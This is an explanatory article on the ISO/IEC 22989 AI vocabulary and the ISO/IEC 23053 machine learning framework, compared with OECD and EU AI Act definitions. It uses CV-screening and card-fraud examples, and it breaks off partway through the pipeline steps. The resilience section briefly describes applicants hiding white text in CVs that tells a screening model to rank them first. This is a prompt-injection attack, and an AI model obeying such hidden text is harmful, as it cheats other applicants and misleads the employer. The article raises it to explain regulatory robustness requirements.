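# ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053, the basic vocabulary and machine learning framework of international AI standards

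## The two standards and their definition of an AI system

ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053 are international standards on artificial intelligence (AI) published in 2022. ISO/IEC 22989 defines the terms that other AI standards use and describes the concepts behind them. ISO/IEC 23053 describes the parts of a machine learning system and the steps by which developers build and run one. In machine learning, a program improves through exposure to data rather than through explicit instructions.

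Both standards come from SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), the joint AI standards committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its parent committee for information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1, proposed it at a plenary meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, and SC 42 first met in April 2018. ISO lists the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, among SC 42's liaison organisations, and each has a stake in a rival definition of an AI system.

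National standards bodies send experts to such committees and vote on the drafts. ISO standards are voluntary unless a contract, a customer or a law requires a company to follow them. A vocabulary standard imposes fewer requirements than most, because the requirements are in other documents that use its terms.

ISO/IEC 23053 came out in June 2022. The vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, followed on 19 July 2022 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*. Most ISO standards cost money, but anyone can download this one free from the site of the ISO/IEC Information Technology Task Force. National bodies voted on a draft amendment to it about generative AI between August and November 2025, according to the copy from SIST, Slovenia's standards institute. A catalogue entry for the European version of the draft gives March 2027 as the publication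 date.

### The ISO definition, phrase by phrase

Entry 3.1.4 of ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs" for "a given set of human-defined objectives". The definition lists content, forecasts, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs.

"Engineered" means built by people, which excludes brains and anthills but does not limit the term to computers. "Such as" leaves the list of outputs open. The list already included "content" in July 2022, more than a year before the OECD added the same word to its definition with generative AI in mind. "Human-defined objectives", now the most dated part of the definition, ties the outputs to a purpose that somebody set.

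Two notes follow the definition. According to Note 1, the system can use "various techniques and approaches related to artificial intelligence" to develop a model for carrying out tasks. A model here is roughly a representation of data, knowledge or a process. According to Note 2, AI systems operate with "varying levels of automation".

The main text of the definition doesn't mention learning, reasoning, inference or any other technique, so a spreadsheet that recommends how many boxes of paper to reorder fits it. Only Note 1 could narrow the definition, but it refers the reader to "artificial intelligence", which entry 3.1.3 defines as "research and development of mechanisms and applications of AI systems". The definitions are therefore circular and don't establish which techniques count.

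The circularity is less of a logical problem than it seems. The main text of 3.1.4 uses no AI term, so a reader can understand "AI system" first and then take "artificial intelligence" as the discipline that produces such systems. Only a note refers back to artificial intelligence, and it says only that the system "can" use such techniques. But the circularity leaves the definition without a clear boundary. The main text is wide enough to include most business software, and the one sentence that might have narrowed it has no independent content. The standard's introduction doesn't help, because its description of AI as a technical field repeats the definition of an AI system almost unchanged.

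Other entries give some idea of what the drafters had in mind. SC 42 defines an expert system as an AI system that gathers knowledge from human experts in some domain and infers solutions from it. It also defines symbolic AI, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules, and subsymbolic AI, which encodes information implicitly, from experience or raw data. These are all clear cases of AI, so they do not help decide whether the spreadsheet counts. That is probably tolerable in a vocabulary, because an organisation that adopts a voluntary standard can decide for itself which of its systems the standard applies to, but a law that attaches duties and fines to the term cannot leave that choice to the people it regulates.

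### Automated, autonomous and heteronomous systems

SC 42 calls a process or system automated if, "under specified conditions", it functions without human intervention. To count as autonomous, a system must be able to modify its own goal or its "intended domain of use" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that operates under such outside constraint is heteronomous.

A system is autonomous only if it can change its own purpose, and almost nothing on the market is meant to do that. A driverless metro train that runs all night is automated, because it starts, brakes and opens its doors by itself. Running unattended does not make it autonomous, because it cannot take up freight haulage or leave its line.

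Under the scheme's literal wording, a weather buoy that nobody controls and that cannot change its goal is neither autonomous nor heteronomous, unless its fixed design counts as outside control. The word "capable" is a harder problem, because the ISO test depends on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has permitted it. If the system learned its behaviour from data, its developers may not know what it could do.

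ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI agent as an "automated entity" that senses and responds to its environment and acts "to achieve its goals". "Automated" is a weaker term than "autonomous", so present-day software agents qualify without being autonomous, although their makers routinely call them that. The definition does not require an agent to be an AI system, so read literally it covers a thermostat. It also refers to the agent's own goals, whereas the definition of an AI system (3.1.4) refers to human-defined objectives. The two definitions are compatible if a goal assigned by a person counts as the agent's own, but the standard does not make this explicit.

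SC 42 defines "general AI" more loosely than the term suggests, as an AI system that handles "a broad range of tasks" at a satisfactory level of performance. It contrasts this with narrow AI, which addresses a specific problem through defined tasks. The entry doesn't specify who must find the performance satisfactory. A chatbot that translates, drafts contracts and writes code arguably meets this definition already. According to a note to the entry, people often use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in a stronger sense, to mean a system that can do every task a human can.

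### The OECD and EU definitions

The OECD's first definition, adopted in 2019, described an AI system as a machine-based system that could, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, and that operated with varying levels of autonomy. The ISO definition clearly resembles it, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces most regulatory and standards definitions back to the OECD. OECD member countries revised the wording in 2023. Under the revised definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", its objectives may be "explicit or implicit", and systems differ in autonomy and in "adaptiveness after deployment".

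The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, follows the 2023 text closely. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is machine-based, is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. That wording is still in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component in Article 3 and added two categories of company, but did not change point 1.

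"Machine-based" is narrower than "engineered". In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), it means "computationally driven", which covers quantum computers and biological systems that provide computing capacity. An old thermostat with a bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms and breaks a circuit, is engineered but doesn't compute anything in the usual sense.

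The OECD dropped "human-defined" because people do not always write down a system's objectives. Its post on the update gives the example of a self-driving system whose programmers make it obey traffic rules. The rules are meant to protect lives, but that objective is not written into the system. The other example is ChatGPT, whose objectives came partly from imitating human text and partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements of the model's answers. A later OECD post, *What is AI?*, adds that the engineer of such a model may not know which objectives are implicit in the data, but maintains that the setting of objectives can always be traced back to a human who began the development. The OECD was therefore not declaring that machines now choose their own objectives, although the first post mentions systems that can learn new ones.

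A language model fits ISO's older phrase, "human-defined objectives", if the objective is the one developers set for training, such as predicting the next word, or the one a user gives in an instruction. It fits badly if the phrase means every aim that shapes the finished system's behaviour, because nobody defined much of what the model picked up from its training text. The first reading is surely the intended one, since the drafters listed content among the outputs. The OECD's newer wording avoids the question by dropping "human-defined".

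The biggest difference between the ISO definition of an AI system and the other two is that ISO's does not require the system to infer. SC 42 does define inference separately, as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises", and notes that a premise can be a fact, a rule, a model, a feature or raw data. The Commission says its own understanding of inference "does not contradict" the ISO entry. This is true but not very useful, because the ISO entry also covers the fixed-rule programs that the EU wants to exclude. If a rule can be a premise, a program that applies one fixed rule to one measured fact is inferring in the ISO sense.

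The exclusion comes from recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. In it, the legislators distinguish AI systems from "simpler traditional software systems" and from systems that automatically execute rules "defined solely by natural persons". They name two kinds of technique that enable inference: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches that work from encoded knowledge. The Commission reads "infers how to" as also covering the building phase, when developers derive a model from data or knowledge, and the OECD reads its own text the same way. Under both readings, whether something is an AI system depends on how it was built as well as what it does, whereas ISO's main text refers only to outputs and objectives.

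Adaptiveness, meaning that the system keeps learning in use, does not determine whether something is an AI system. ISO leaves it out of the definition in 3.1.4 and gives "continuous learning" a separate entry. The EU definition says only that a system "may" be adaptive, and the Commission confirms that this makes adaptiveness optional. Adaptiveness matters a good deal in assessing safety, though. The OECD points out that later adaptation can invalidate an assurance of safety given at deployment, so an assessor would have to vouch for all future versions of the system.

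"Autonomy" is the word most likely to mislead. The OECD defines it as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement, once people have delegated a process to it. Recital 12 of the EU AI Act describes it as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". Both meanings are close to what SC 42 calls "automation", the word used in ISO's Note 2 where the OECD's 2019 text had "autonomy". The EU threshold is also very low. The Commission counts a system as autonomous even if a person must type in every input, as long as the system generates the output by itself. A supplier may therefore be right to declare a product "not autonomous" under ISO/IEC 22989, even though it has ample autonomy under the Act.

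### Five systems under the three definitions

The ISO column below follows the main text of 3.1.4. A reader who takes Note 1 to require AI techniques would probably exclude the thermostat and the tax calculator, though the standard does not list which techniques qualify.

| System | ISO/IEC 22989 | OECD (2023) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic thermostat with one switching rule | Yes. People engineered it, and its on/off decision serves a temperature that a person set. | Arguable. It turns input into a decision that affects a room, but a single rule is barely a model. | No. It executes a rule that people wrote. |
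| Hand-written tax calculator | Yes. The list of outputs is open, and the sum due serves a human-defined objective. | Arguable. Human-written rules count as input, and the OECD sets no minimum complexity. | No. Programmers wrote every rule, and the software only executes them. |
| Linear regression of house prices | Yes. It produces forecasts, and SC 42 gives regression as an example of a task. | Yes. It derives a model from data and makes predictions. | Disputed. It learns from data, but the Commission mentions linear regression among methods outside the definition. |
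| Rule-based expert system | Yes. SC 42 defines an expert system as a kind of AI system. | Yes. Knowledge-based systems are one of the OECD's main categories. | Usually yes. The Commission lists expert systems as AI but also refers to "non-AI" ones. |
| Language-model coding agent | Yes. It generates content and decisions for a task that a person assigned. | Yes. Its objectives are partly explicit and partly implicit in training data. | Yes. It rests on machine learning and works with some independence. |

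The OECD's two "arguable" entries are intentional. In its post, the OECD accepts that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software, says its definition includes simple systems, and expects regulators to add their own criteria. One of its examples of an AI system with implicit objectives is a driving system with a rule to stop at red lights, and that rule alone is no more complex than a thermostat's.

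The EU's definition of an AI system is hard to apply to plain regression. A program that fits house prices to floor area and location learns a mapping from labelled examples and applies it to new ones. The Commission's guidelines describe supervised learning, their first example of a technique that counts, in the same way. Yet the guidelines also exclude systems that improve or approximate "traditional, well established" optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission grants that these systems can infer, but says they do not go beyond "basic data processing". This passage may cover only software that speeds up other calculations, like the learned components in weather simulations that it goes on to describe, in which case the house-price model is still an AI system. On a broader reading, it excludes every plain regression.

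The supporting tests do not settle the matter. Long-established use is supposed to indicate that a method is basic, but neural networks are decades old too. Another passage excludes systems whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" can achieve. Its examples are mostly averages, such as forecasting a stock at its historical mean price or tomorrow's temperature from last week's. A regression with several variables ought to beat an average, but the Commission does not specify by how much it would have to do so.

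Expert systems raise a different difficulty, because people write their rules. The Commission counts early programs for medical diagnosis as AI, since they encode the knowledge of a range of doctors and use it to draw conclusions about a patient. They presumably differ from the tax calculator in having an inference engine that chains the rules together and reaches conclusions nobody wrote out case by case. But a large tax program with thousands of interacting conditions does something similar, and a small expert system may do very little of it. The Commission also mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" in passing, but does not say which ones it means.

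The OECD and the Commission interpret nearly the same wording differently, as their chess examples show. The OECD's post discusses Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, as a symbolic AI system whose good moves come largely from its "prodigious ability to reason" about how a game might continue. The Commission excludes classical heuristics from the definition and gives as an example a chess program that searches ahead by minimax (assuming best play from both sides) and scores positions with a heuristic function. That fairly describes how Deep Blue worked. A few pages earlier, the Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the approaches that the definition covers.

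The European Commission's guidelines are not binding. The Commission first released them in February 2025 and adopted the final version that July, and it acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. In a commentary for Conventus Law, lawyers at the firm Linklaters complain that the guidelines "leave plenty of grey". They doubt that this matters much, because the Act's heavier duties apply to a few kinds of use, and the sophisticated technology behind those will often clearly be an AI system. That is right for coding agents and face recognition but less convincing for lending. The Act classes the assessment of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and banks have long done it with logistic regression, a method the Commission names in the disputed paragraph. A credit scorecard built this way is an AI system under ISO/IEC 22989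 and under the OECD's definition, but whether the EU's high-risk rules apply to it depends on how a court would read that paragraph.

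## Stakeholder roles and trustworthiness properties

Once an organisation knows that a product is an AI system, it has to work out its own part in making, selling or using it. In clause 5.19 of ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42 sorts the parties around an AI system into six groups. Pivot Point Security's *AI Partner, AI Provider and/or AI Producer* (2025), a consultancy's guide for companies seeking certification, lists them with their sub-roles:

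- AI provider: supplies products or services that use AI systems. An AI platform provider lets customers build AI products of their own, while an AI product or service provider supplies something they can use directly or integrate.
- AI producer: designs, develops, tests and deploys products or services that use AI systems. The sub-role is AI developer.
- AI customer: uses an AI product or service, or passes it on to AI users, the sub-role.
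- AI partner: provides services to producers and providers. The sub-roles are system integrator, data provider, evaluator and auditor.
- AI subject: a person or organisation that an AI system affects, either as a data subject or as an "other subject".
- Relevant authorities: policy makers, who set legal requirements, and regulators, who enforce them.

SC 42 restated most of these roles in ISO/IEC 5339, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance for AI Applications* (2024). One party can have several roles, and these can change over a system's life. A customer has a business relationship with the provider, but a user need not have one. An employer that pays for software is therefore a customer, and the recruiter who reviews the software's results is a user.

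The partner group is the least neatly defined. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a partner works for the producer and the provider as part of a business relationship. This description fits a company that sells training data, but it fits an auditor less well, because auditors are supposed to be independent and customers hire them too. URM Consulting describes the auditor's job more broadly, as auditing organisations that produce, provide or use AI.

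### A CV-screening service under both schemes

Suppose a firm takes a language model that another company trained, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on old job applications, and sells a service that ranks CVs. An employer buys the service, an auditor tests it, and the employer interviews the top-ranked applicants. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The rules for high-risk uses in that annex apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

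| Party | Role in ISO/IEC 22989 | Role in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the original model | AI producer, and AI platform provider if others build on the model through its service | Provider of a general-purpose AI model, if the model is general enough and is on the EU market |
| Screening firm | AI producer and AI provider, and a customer of the model's maker | Provider of the screening system, and a "downstream provider" because it integrates a model |
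| EU company that brings in a foreign firm's service under the foreign name | AI provider | Importer |
| Reseller | AI provider | Distributor |
| Employer | AI customer, with its recruiters as AI users | Deployer |
| Auditor | AI partner | None, unless it acts as a conformity assessment body |
| Applicants | AI subjects | Affected persons, a term that Article 3 does not define |

The screening firm's double role under ISO/IEC 22989 is a judgement call. Danny Manimbo, who leads AI certification work at the audit firm Schellman, told Pivot Point Security about a similar client, which gives a third party's image-processing model additional training for particular healthcare providers. Manimbo considers the client both a provider and a producer, but calls this a grey area and leaves the decision to the client. A company's role affects which controls it applies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard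 for AI management systems.

### Two meanings of "provider"

Under ISO/IEC 22989, an organisation is an AI provider if it supplies something that uses AI, regardless of who built it or whose name is on it. Pivot Point Security even counts cloud hosts and data centre operators as AI providers. Under Article 3(3) of the EU AI Act, a provider is an organisation that develops an AI system or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A reseller that leaves the maker's name on the product is therefore a provider under the ISO/IEC standard but a distributor under the Act.

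If the employer hires a contractor to build a private screening tool and runs it under the employer's own name, the employer becomes both the provider and the deployer under the Act. The contractor may have no role under the Act. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says this of developers that place nothing on the market themselves, but adds that they can also be providers if they market a component such as a general-purpose model. Under ISO/IEC 22989, by contrast, the contractor is the AI developer and the employer is mainly a customer.

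A company can also become an EU provider without building or commissioning anything. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, importers, distributors, deployers and other third parties become providers of a high-risk system if they rebrand it, substantially modify it, or change a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. An employer that asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants may well have changed its purpose in this way, but the employer's ISO role is still customer, because it is using a product it bought. Employers are probably more likely to overlook this mismatch than any of the others.

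"Deploy" and "subject" also have different meanings in the ISO/IEC standards and the EU AI Act. SC 42 includes deploying in the producer's work, whereas the Act's deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, which in the hiring example is the employer. Under Article 3(58), a "subject" is only a person who takes part in real-world testing, so an applicant in an ordinary hiring round is a subject only in the ISO sense. An applicant who polishes a CV with a chatbot at home is an AI user under ISO/IEC 22989 but not a deployer under the Act, whose definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

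The EU AI Act has a partial equivalent for the AI subject, the affected person. Advisera's vendor comparison, *AI roles according to ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act*, gives no direct equivalent for the subject, the producer or the partner. Article 86, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces, entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. The right applies when a decision is based on the output of most Annex III systems and has legal or similarly significant effects, if the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected applicant could often use this right. Earlier applicants whose CVs went into the fine-tuning data are also AI subjects, but the service never ranked them, so they have no decision to ask about.

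Apart from such rights, the Act mostly relies on companies to look after the people their systems affect. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), on the use of explainable AI (XAI) for compliance, criticizes legislators for trusting the provider and the deployer to account for the perspectives of end users and affected parties. SC 42's vocabulary at least gives subjects their own role, although that role carries no rights.

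Most of the mismatch arises because the two schemes serve different purposes. SC 42 describes roles so that organisations can divide up the work, and overlapping roles do no harm there. Legislators need to know whom to hold responsible, and it is easier to establish whose name is on a product than who had a share in developing it. Documents that have to serve both purposes can sensibly borrow from each scheme. In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) built a machine-readable vocabulary for recording AI risks, taking "provider" from the Act and "developer" from ISO/IEC 22989, and keeping the AI subject separate. They also warn that the terminology of the European standards now in preparation is "not necessarily fully consistent with the AI Act".

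### Trustworthiness and whose expectations count

Entry 3.5.16 of ISO/IEC 22989 defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". The full entry is in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, an online working document that compares terms in twenty standards and reports, some of which were still drafts at the time. According to the entry's notes, the characteristics that matter depend on the sector, product, data and technology. Note 2 gives twelve examples, including reliability, privacy, safety and usability.

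Clause 5.15 also lists trustworthiness properties, but only reliability, resilience and transparency appear both there and among the twelve examples in Note 2. Clause 5.15 has headings for robustness, controllability, explainability, predictability, and bias and fairness, none of which are in the note. The two lists don't formally conflict, because the note's list is open-ended, but their differences confirm that "trustworthiness" is an umbrella term with no fixed set of properties.

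The word "verifiable" limits the definition more. SC 42 defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that "specified requirements have been fulfilled", and notes that verification shows only that a product conforms to its specification. Someone therefore has to turn an expectation into a requirement before anyone can check it. The employer expects the screening service not to miss good candidates. The screening firm might write this as a requirement that the top fifth of the ranking include nine in ten of the applicants experienced recruiters would interview, and test it on a thousand old applications. Applicants expect proper consideration, but the firm has probably never asked them what that means, and its specification may not mention it.

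Validation is a separate term for confirming that the requirements for a specific intended use have been met. In an earlier SC 42 report, verification establishes that the system "was built right" and validation that "the right system was built". Validation would detect a service that meets its specification but does not help the employer choose welders, but it might miss one that helps the employer at the applicants' expense, because the employer's use is the intended one.

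Expectations can also conflict. An employer with 2,000 applications wants twenty names by the morning, while many of the applicants want a person to read what they wrote. The service can verifiably meet the first expectation and fail the second, and the definition contains no rule for deciding whether it is then trustworthy. Low expectations cause a different problem. If an applicant expects a machine to discard the CV unread, a service that does so still meets that expectation.

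The best defence of this definition is that a vocabulary should not rank employers above applicants or applicants above employers. On this reading, "trustworthy" is incomplete unless the speaker says for whom, in what respect and on what evidence, and a supplier that leaves these out has claimed very little. That is a reasonable way to use the term, but it means that two screening services tested against different expectations are not comparable. This undercuts the hope ISO/IEC express in the standard's introduction that properties like trustworthiness will help stakeholders "compare the quality of available solutions on the market".

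### Robustness, reliability and resilience

SC 42 defines robustness as the "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", which no system can do. The screening service will rank CVs less well, or not at all, if they arrive as blurred photographs, in a language missing from its training data, or during a power cut. The definition also sets no minimum level of performance, so a program that shuffles CVs at random, and performs about equally badly in all circumstances, comes closer to meeting it than any real product.

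Other SC 42 documents suggest a more useful reading. According to a note in a 2021 report on neural networks, the report deals mainly with changes in input data, but the definition is broad so that it doesn't exclude hardware failure and other circumstances. On this reading, "any" means that no type of disturbance is excluded in advance, and whoever claims robustness must say which types they tested. The Bureau of Indian Standards text adds that the level of performance is what developers intend and what customers and users require, which addresses the problem of the random shuffler. A draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, on testing neural networks, refers to performance under "locally varying conditions". Testers of the screening service could change a CV's font, reorder its sections or replace "managed" with "led", then check that its rank hardly changes.

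Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. This fits the ISO definition of robustness only if robustness is a matter of degree. If it meant unchanged performance under literally any circumstances, no system would have it and there could be no appropriate level.

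Reliability is the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". A reliable screening service gives the same CV the same score on Monday and on Friday. A service that uses a language model may not, because many such products choose their words partly at random. In ISO/IEC 5339, reliability means performing required functions under stated conditions for a specific period, so reliability roughly concerns normal conditions and robustness abnormal ones. SC 42 does not always separate the two properties. In ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, robustness is a sub-characteristic of reliability.

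Resilience, in ISO/IEC 22989, is the ability to "recover operational condition quickly following an incident". If a server fails on the closing date for job applications, a resilient service is back within minutes with no CVs missing. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies, but there the word mostly means withstanding such problems, which is closer to ISO's robustness.

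The Act also requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. For example, some job applicants hide white text in a CV that instructs the model to rank it first. Fast recovery does not help here, because nothing has stopped working. An engineer who relied on backup servers alone would follow the ISO definition of resilience but miss much of what the Act requires.

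### Control, explanation and disclosure

Controllability is the property of an AI system that allows "a human or another external agent" to intervene in its functioning. The screening service is controllable if a recruiter or a monitoring program can halt a ranking run. The definition is deliberately limited to the means of intervention and does not cover whether anyone is watching, knows when to act or could act in time.

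The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, is much more demanding. Natural persons must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, so a monitoring program cannot replace them. The provider must enable them, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Only the ability to interrupt the system clearly matches ISO's controllability. For example, a recruiter who ignores the ranking and interviews somebody from the bottom of the list overrides the output but does not change how the system functions.

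Recital 73, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, adds that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it cannot override and should respond to the human operator. This is compatible with the ISO definition, since a system that can defeat an intervention does not really "allow" it. Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's "level of autonomy". This wording is riskier, because an engineer who read it in ISO's narrower sense would conclude that a system that ranks CVs has no autonomy and needs little oversight.

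Explainability is the property of expressing the important factors that influence a system's results "in a way that humans can understand". A note adds that an explanation answers the question "Why?" without arguing that the result was optimal. The screening service might report that six years of welding raised an applicant's score and a missing safety certificate lowered it. A language model can produce such a sentence whether or not those factors affected the score. The definition is best read strictly, so that the sentence counts as an explanation only if they did. The definition does not specify which humans must understand the explanation, and a list of numerical feature weights may satisfy the screening firm's engineers while being meaningless to an applicant. Article 86 is broader in one respect, because the applicant can ask about the main elements of the employer's decision as well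 as the system's role in it.

A system is predictable if it enables stakeholders to make "reliable assumptions" about its output. SC 42 adapted this definition from a report on privacy engineering, where the assumptions concerned personal data. Predictability differs from reliability because a ranker can give the same CV the same score every time even if recruiters can't guess what that score will be. Predictability also suits some stakeholders better than others. If applicants learn that the phrase "stakeholder management" adds points, they can better predict their scores, but the ranker becomes less useful to the employer.

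SC 42 defines transparency separately for organisations and systems. An organisation is transparent if it communicates "appropriate activities and decisions" to relevant stakeholders in a comprehensive, accessible and understandable manner. A system is transparent if "appropriate information about the system" is available to them, such as its performance, limitations, design choices and data sources, but the definition does not require this information to be understandable. The screening firm would show organisational transparency by telling customers that it had replaced the underlying model and why, and system transparency by giving them documentation of the new model's error rates.

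"Appropriate" and "relevant" give a supplier wide discretion. It could decide, for example, that applicants are not relevant stakeholders. But the qualifiers have a legitimate purpose because, according to the notes, disclosure can violate security, privacy or confidentiality requirements, as publishing the CVs used for fine-tuning would. The sensible reading is that a supplier should have such a reason for whatever it withholds.

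### Bias without unfairness

ISO defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others", where treatment includes perception, observation, representation, prediction and decision. By this definition, a service that ranks qualified welders above unqualified ones for a welding job is biased, even though the employer wants it to make that distinction. A screening firm that advertises a "bias-free" ranking is therefore not using the word in the ISO sense, because ranking systematically places some candidates above others.

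The neutral definition of bias helps the auditor separate measurement from judgement. Data can show whether the service gives lower scores to applicants with career gaps. Whether it should do so depends on the reasons for the gaps, the job and the law, and people will disagree. The Bureau of Indian Standards text treats fairness as a matter of judgement, describing it as a human perception based on personal and societal norms. Calling fairness a perception seems too weak, since discrimination law applies whether or not anyone perceives unfairness, but the separation is sound. The drawback of the neutral definition is that most readers will take "the auditor found bias" as an accusation. SC 42 evidently noticed this, because it put "unwanted bias" in the title of a later specification.

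The ISO definition of bias cannot be used directly in the AI Act. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence later inputs. A hiring screening service runs this risk if it retrains on the people its customers hired, because it helped choose them. But if "biased" had its ISO meaning, the requirement would cover any systematic preference, including the preference for qualified welders. The legislators must have meant unwanted bias, but Article 3 does not define the word.

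### Competing definitions in SC 42's matrix

The ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 matrix shows that the committee's documents have not always defined these terms the same way. In ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 overview of trustworthiness, bias is "favouritism towards some things, people or groups over others". ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 report on bias, has the neutral wording that went into ISO/IEC 22989. In ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 software-testing report also covered by the matrix, bias is a measure of the distance between a model's prediction and "a desired fair prediction". Preferring qualified welders is bias under the neutral wording, but it is hardly favouritism in the ordinary sense. Under the software-testing definition, whether it is bias depends on which ranking someone has already decided is fair.

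Definitions of autonomy vary at least as much. TR 24028 defines an autonomous system as one "governed by its own rules as the result of self-learning" and not subject to external control. The software-testing report defines autonomy as the ability to work "for sustained periods without human intervention", which is close to what ISO/IEC 22989 calls automation. A screening service that ranks CVs unattended all weekend is autonomous under the software-testing definition but not under the ISO/IEC 22989 definition. Under TR 24028, its status would depend on whether it learned its own rules and whether the employer's ability to switch it off counts as external control.

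These differences arose partly because the committee changed its definitions over time. In the matrix, the rows for bias and autonomy both contain the symbol for an "early working definition now deprecated". ISO/IEC 22989 is the later text and is meant for general use, so its wording should normally prevail. However, ISO/IEC 5339, published in 2024, still cites TR 24028 as the source of its list of trustworthiness elements, and a reader who follows that reference will find bias defined as favouritism. An auditor who reports that the screening service is biased should therefore name the document whose definition they used.

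## The machine learning framework of ISO/IEC 23053

Most AI systems now on the market use machine learning, the subject of ISO/IEC 23053. The standard, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2022), covers the parts of a machine learning system in clause 6, the ways of training a model in clause 7, and the steps from collecting data to running the product in clause 8. SC 42 wrote it for non-specialists as well as experts, and says in the introduction that it does not intend words such as "learning" and "decisions" to anthropomorphise machine learning.

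### Task, model, data and tools

Clause 6 divides a machine learning system into four elements. One is the task, which is the problem to solve. The standard has headings for five kinds of task: regression (predicting a number), classification (choosing a category), clustering (grouping similar items), anomaly detection (finding unusual items) and dimensionality reduction (condensing many variables into a few). Generating text or images has no heading and would have to go under "other tasks".

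A bank that wants to stop card fraud can treat this as a classification task if it has past payments that staff have marked as fraudulent or genuine. Without such labels, it can try anomaly detection, but an unusual payment isn't necessarily fraudulent. For example, a customer travelling abroad can make many genuine payments that are unusual for them.

The bank uses the model to score a new payment. ISO/IEC 22989 defines a model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of something, such as a physical object, a process or a set of data. It separately defines a machine learning model as a mathematical construct that produces inferences or predictions from input.

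The bank needs training data to fit the model, validation data to compare candidate models, and test data to assess the final one. The finished system then scores production data, which here means live payments.

The tools are the methods that developers apply to the data: data preparation, algorithms, optimisation methods and evaluation metrics. Algorithms and models are different elements in the framework, although people often use the two words interchangeably. An algorithm is a procedure that produces a model from data, so a bank that runs the same algorithm on last year's payments and again on this year's gets two models.

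### How a model can learn

Clause 7 describes six approaches to machine learning. In supervised learning, every training example has a label, such as "fraud" or "genuine". In unsupervised learning, the algorithm looks for structure in unlabelled examples, such as groups of customers with similar spending habits. Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, which suits a bank whose investigators have time to check only a fraction of payments.

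Self-supervised learning takes its labels from the data itself. The bank could hide the type of shop in each payment record and train a model to predict it from the other fields. Developers do the same with text when they train a language model to predict the next word. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives rewards. A system that decides when to ask a customer to confirm a payment might gain points for stopping fraud and lose them for bothering honest customers. Transfer learning adapts a model trained for one problem to another, so the bank might start with a model of credit card fraud and adapt it to debit cards.

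These approaches can be combined. Developers usually train a chatbot by self-supervised learning on a large body of text, then by supervised learning on example answers and reinforcement learning from the judgements of people or other models. The 2022 framework therefore already named the main methods used to train modern language models, although it covers self-supervised learning in less than a page.

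### The pipeline, step by step

Clause 8 sets out the machine learning pipeline in six steps.

**Data acquisition.** The bank collects two years of payments, along with the fraud reports. Customers may take weeks to notice a fraud, so some of the most recent payments labelled genuine are frauds that nobody has reported yet.

During data preparation, staff remove duplicates, fill gaps, and compute useful variables such as the time since the card's last use. They also delete fields that reveal whether a payment was fraudulent but aren't available when it is made. For example, if the records include the date on which the bank blocked a card, a model will learn to associate blocked cards with fraud, but the bank blocks the card only after the fraudulent payment. Staff then split the data, preferably by date, so that the test resembles predicting future payments.

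In the modelling step, developers choose algorithms, train several candidate models and compare them. Although the comparison uses validation data, it is part of modelling, not of the validation step that follows.

**Verification and validation.** The bank first checks the chosen model against its specification, which might require it to detect at least 75% of frauds and return a result within a tenth of a second. The bank then checks whether the model suits its intended use, because a model could meet the specification and still produce more alerts than the fraud team can investigate.

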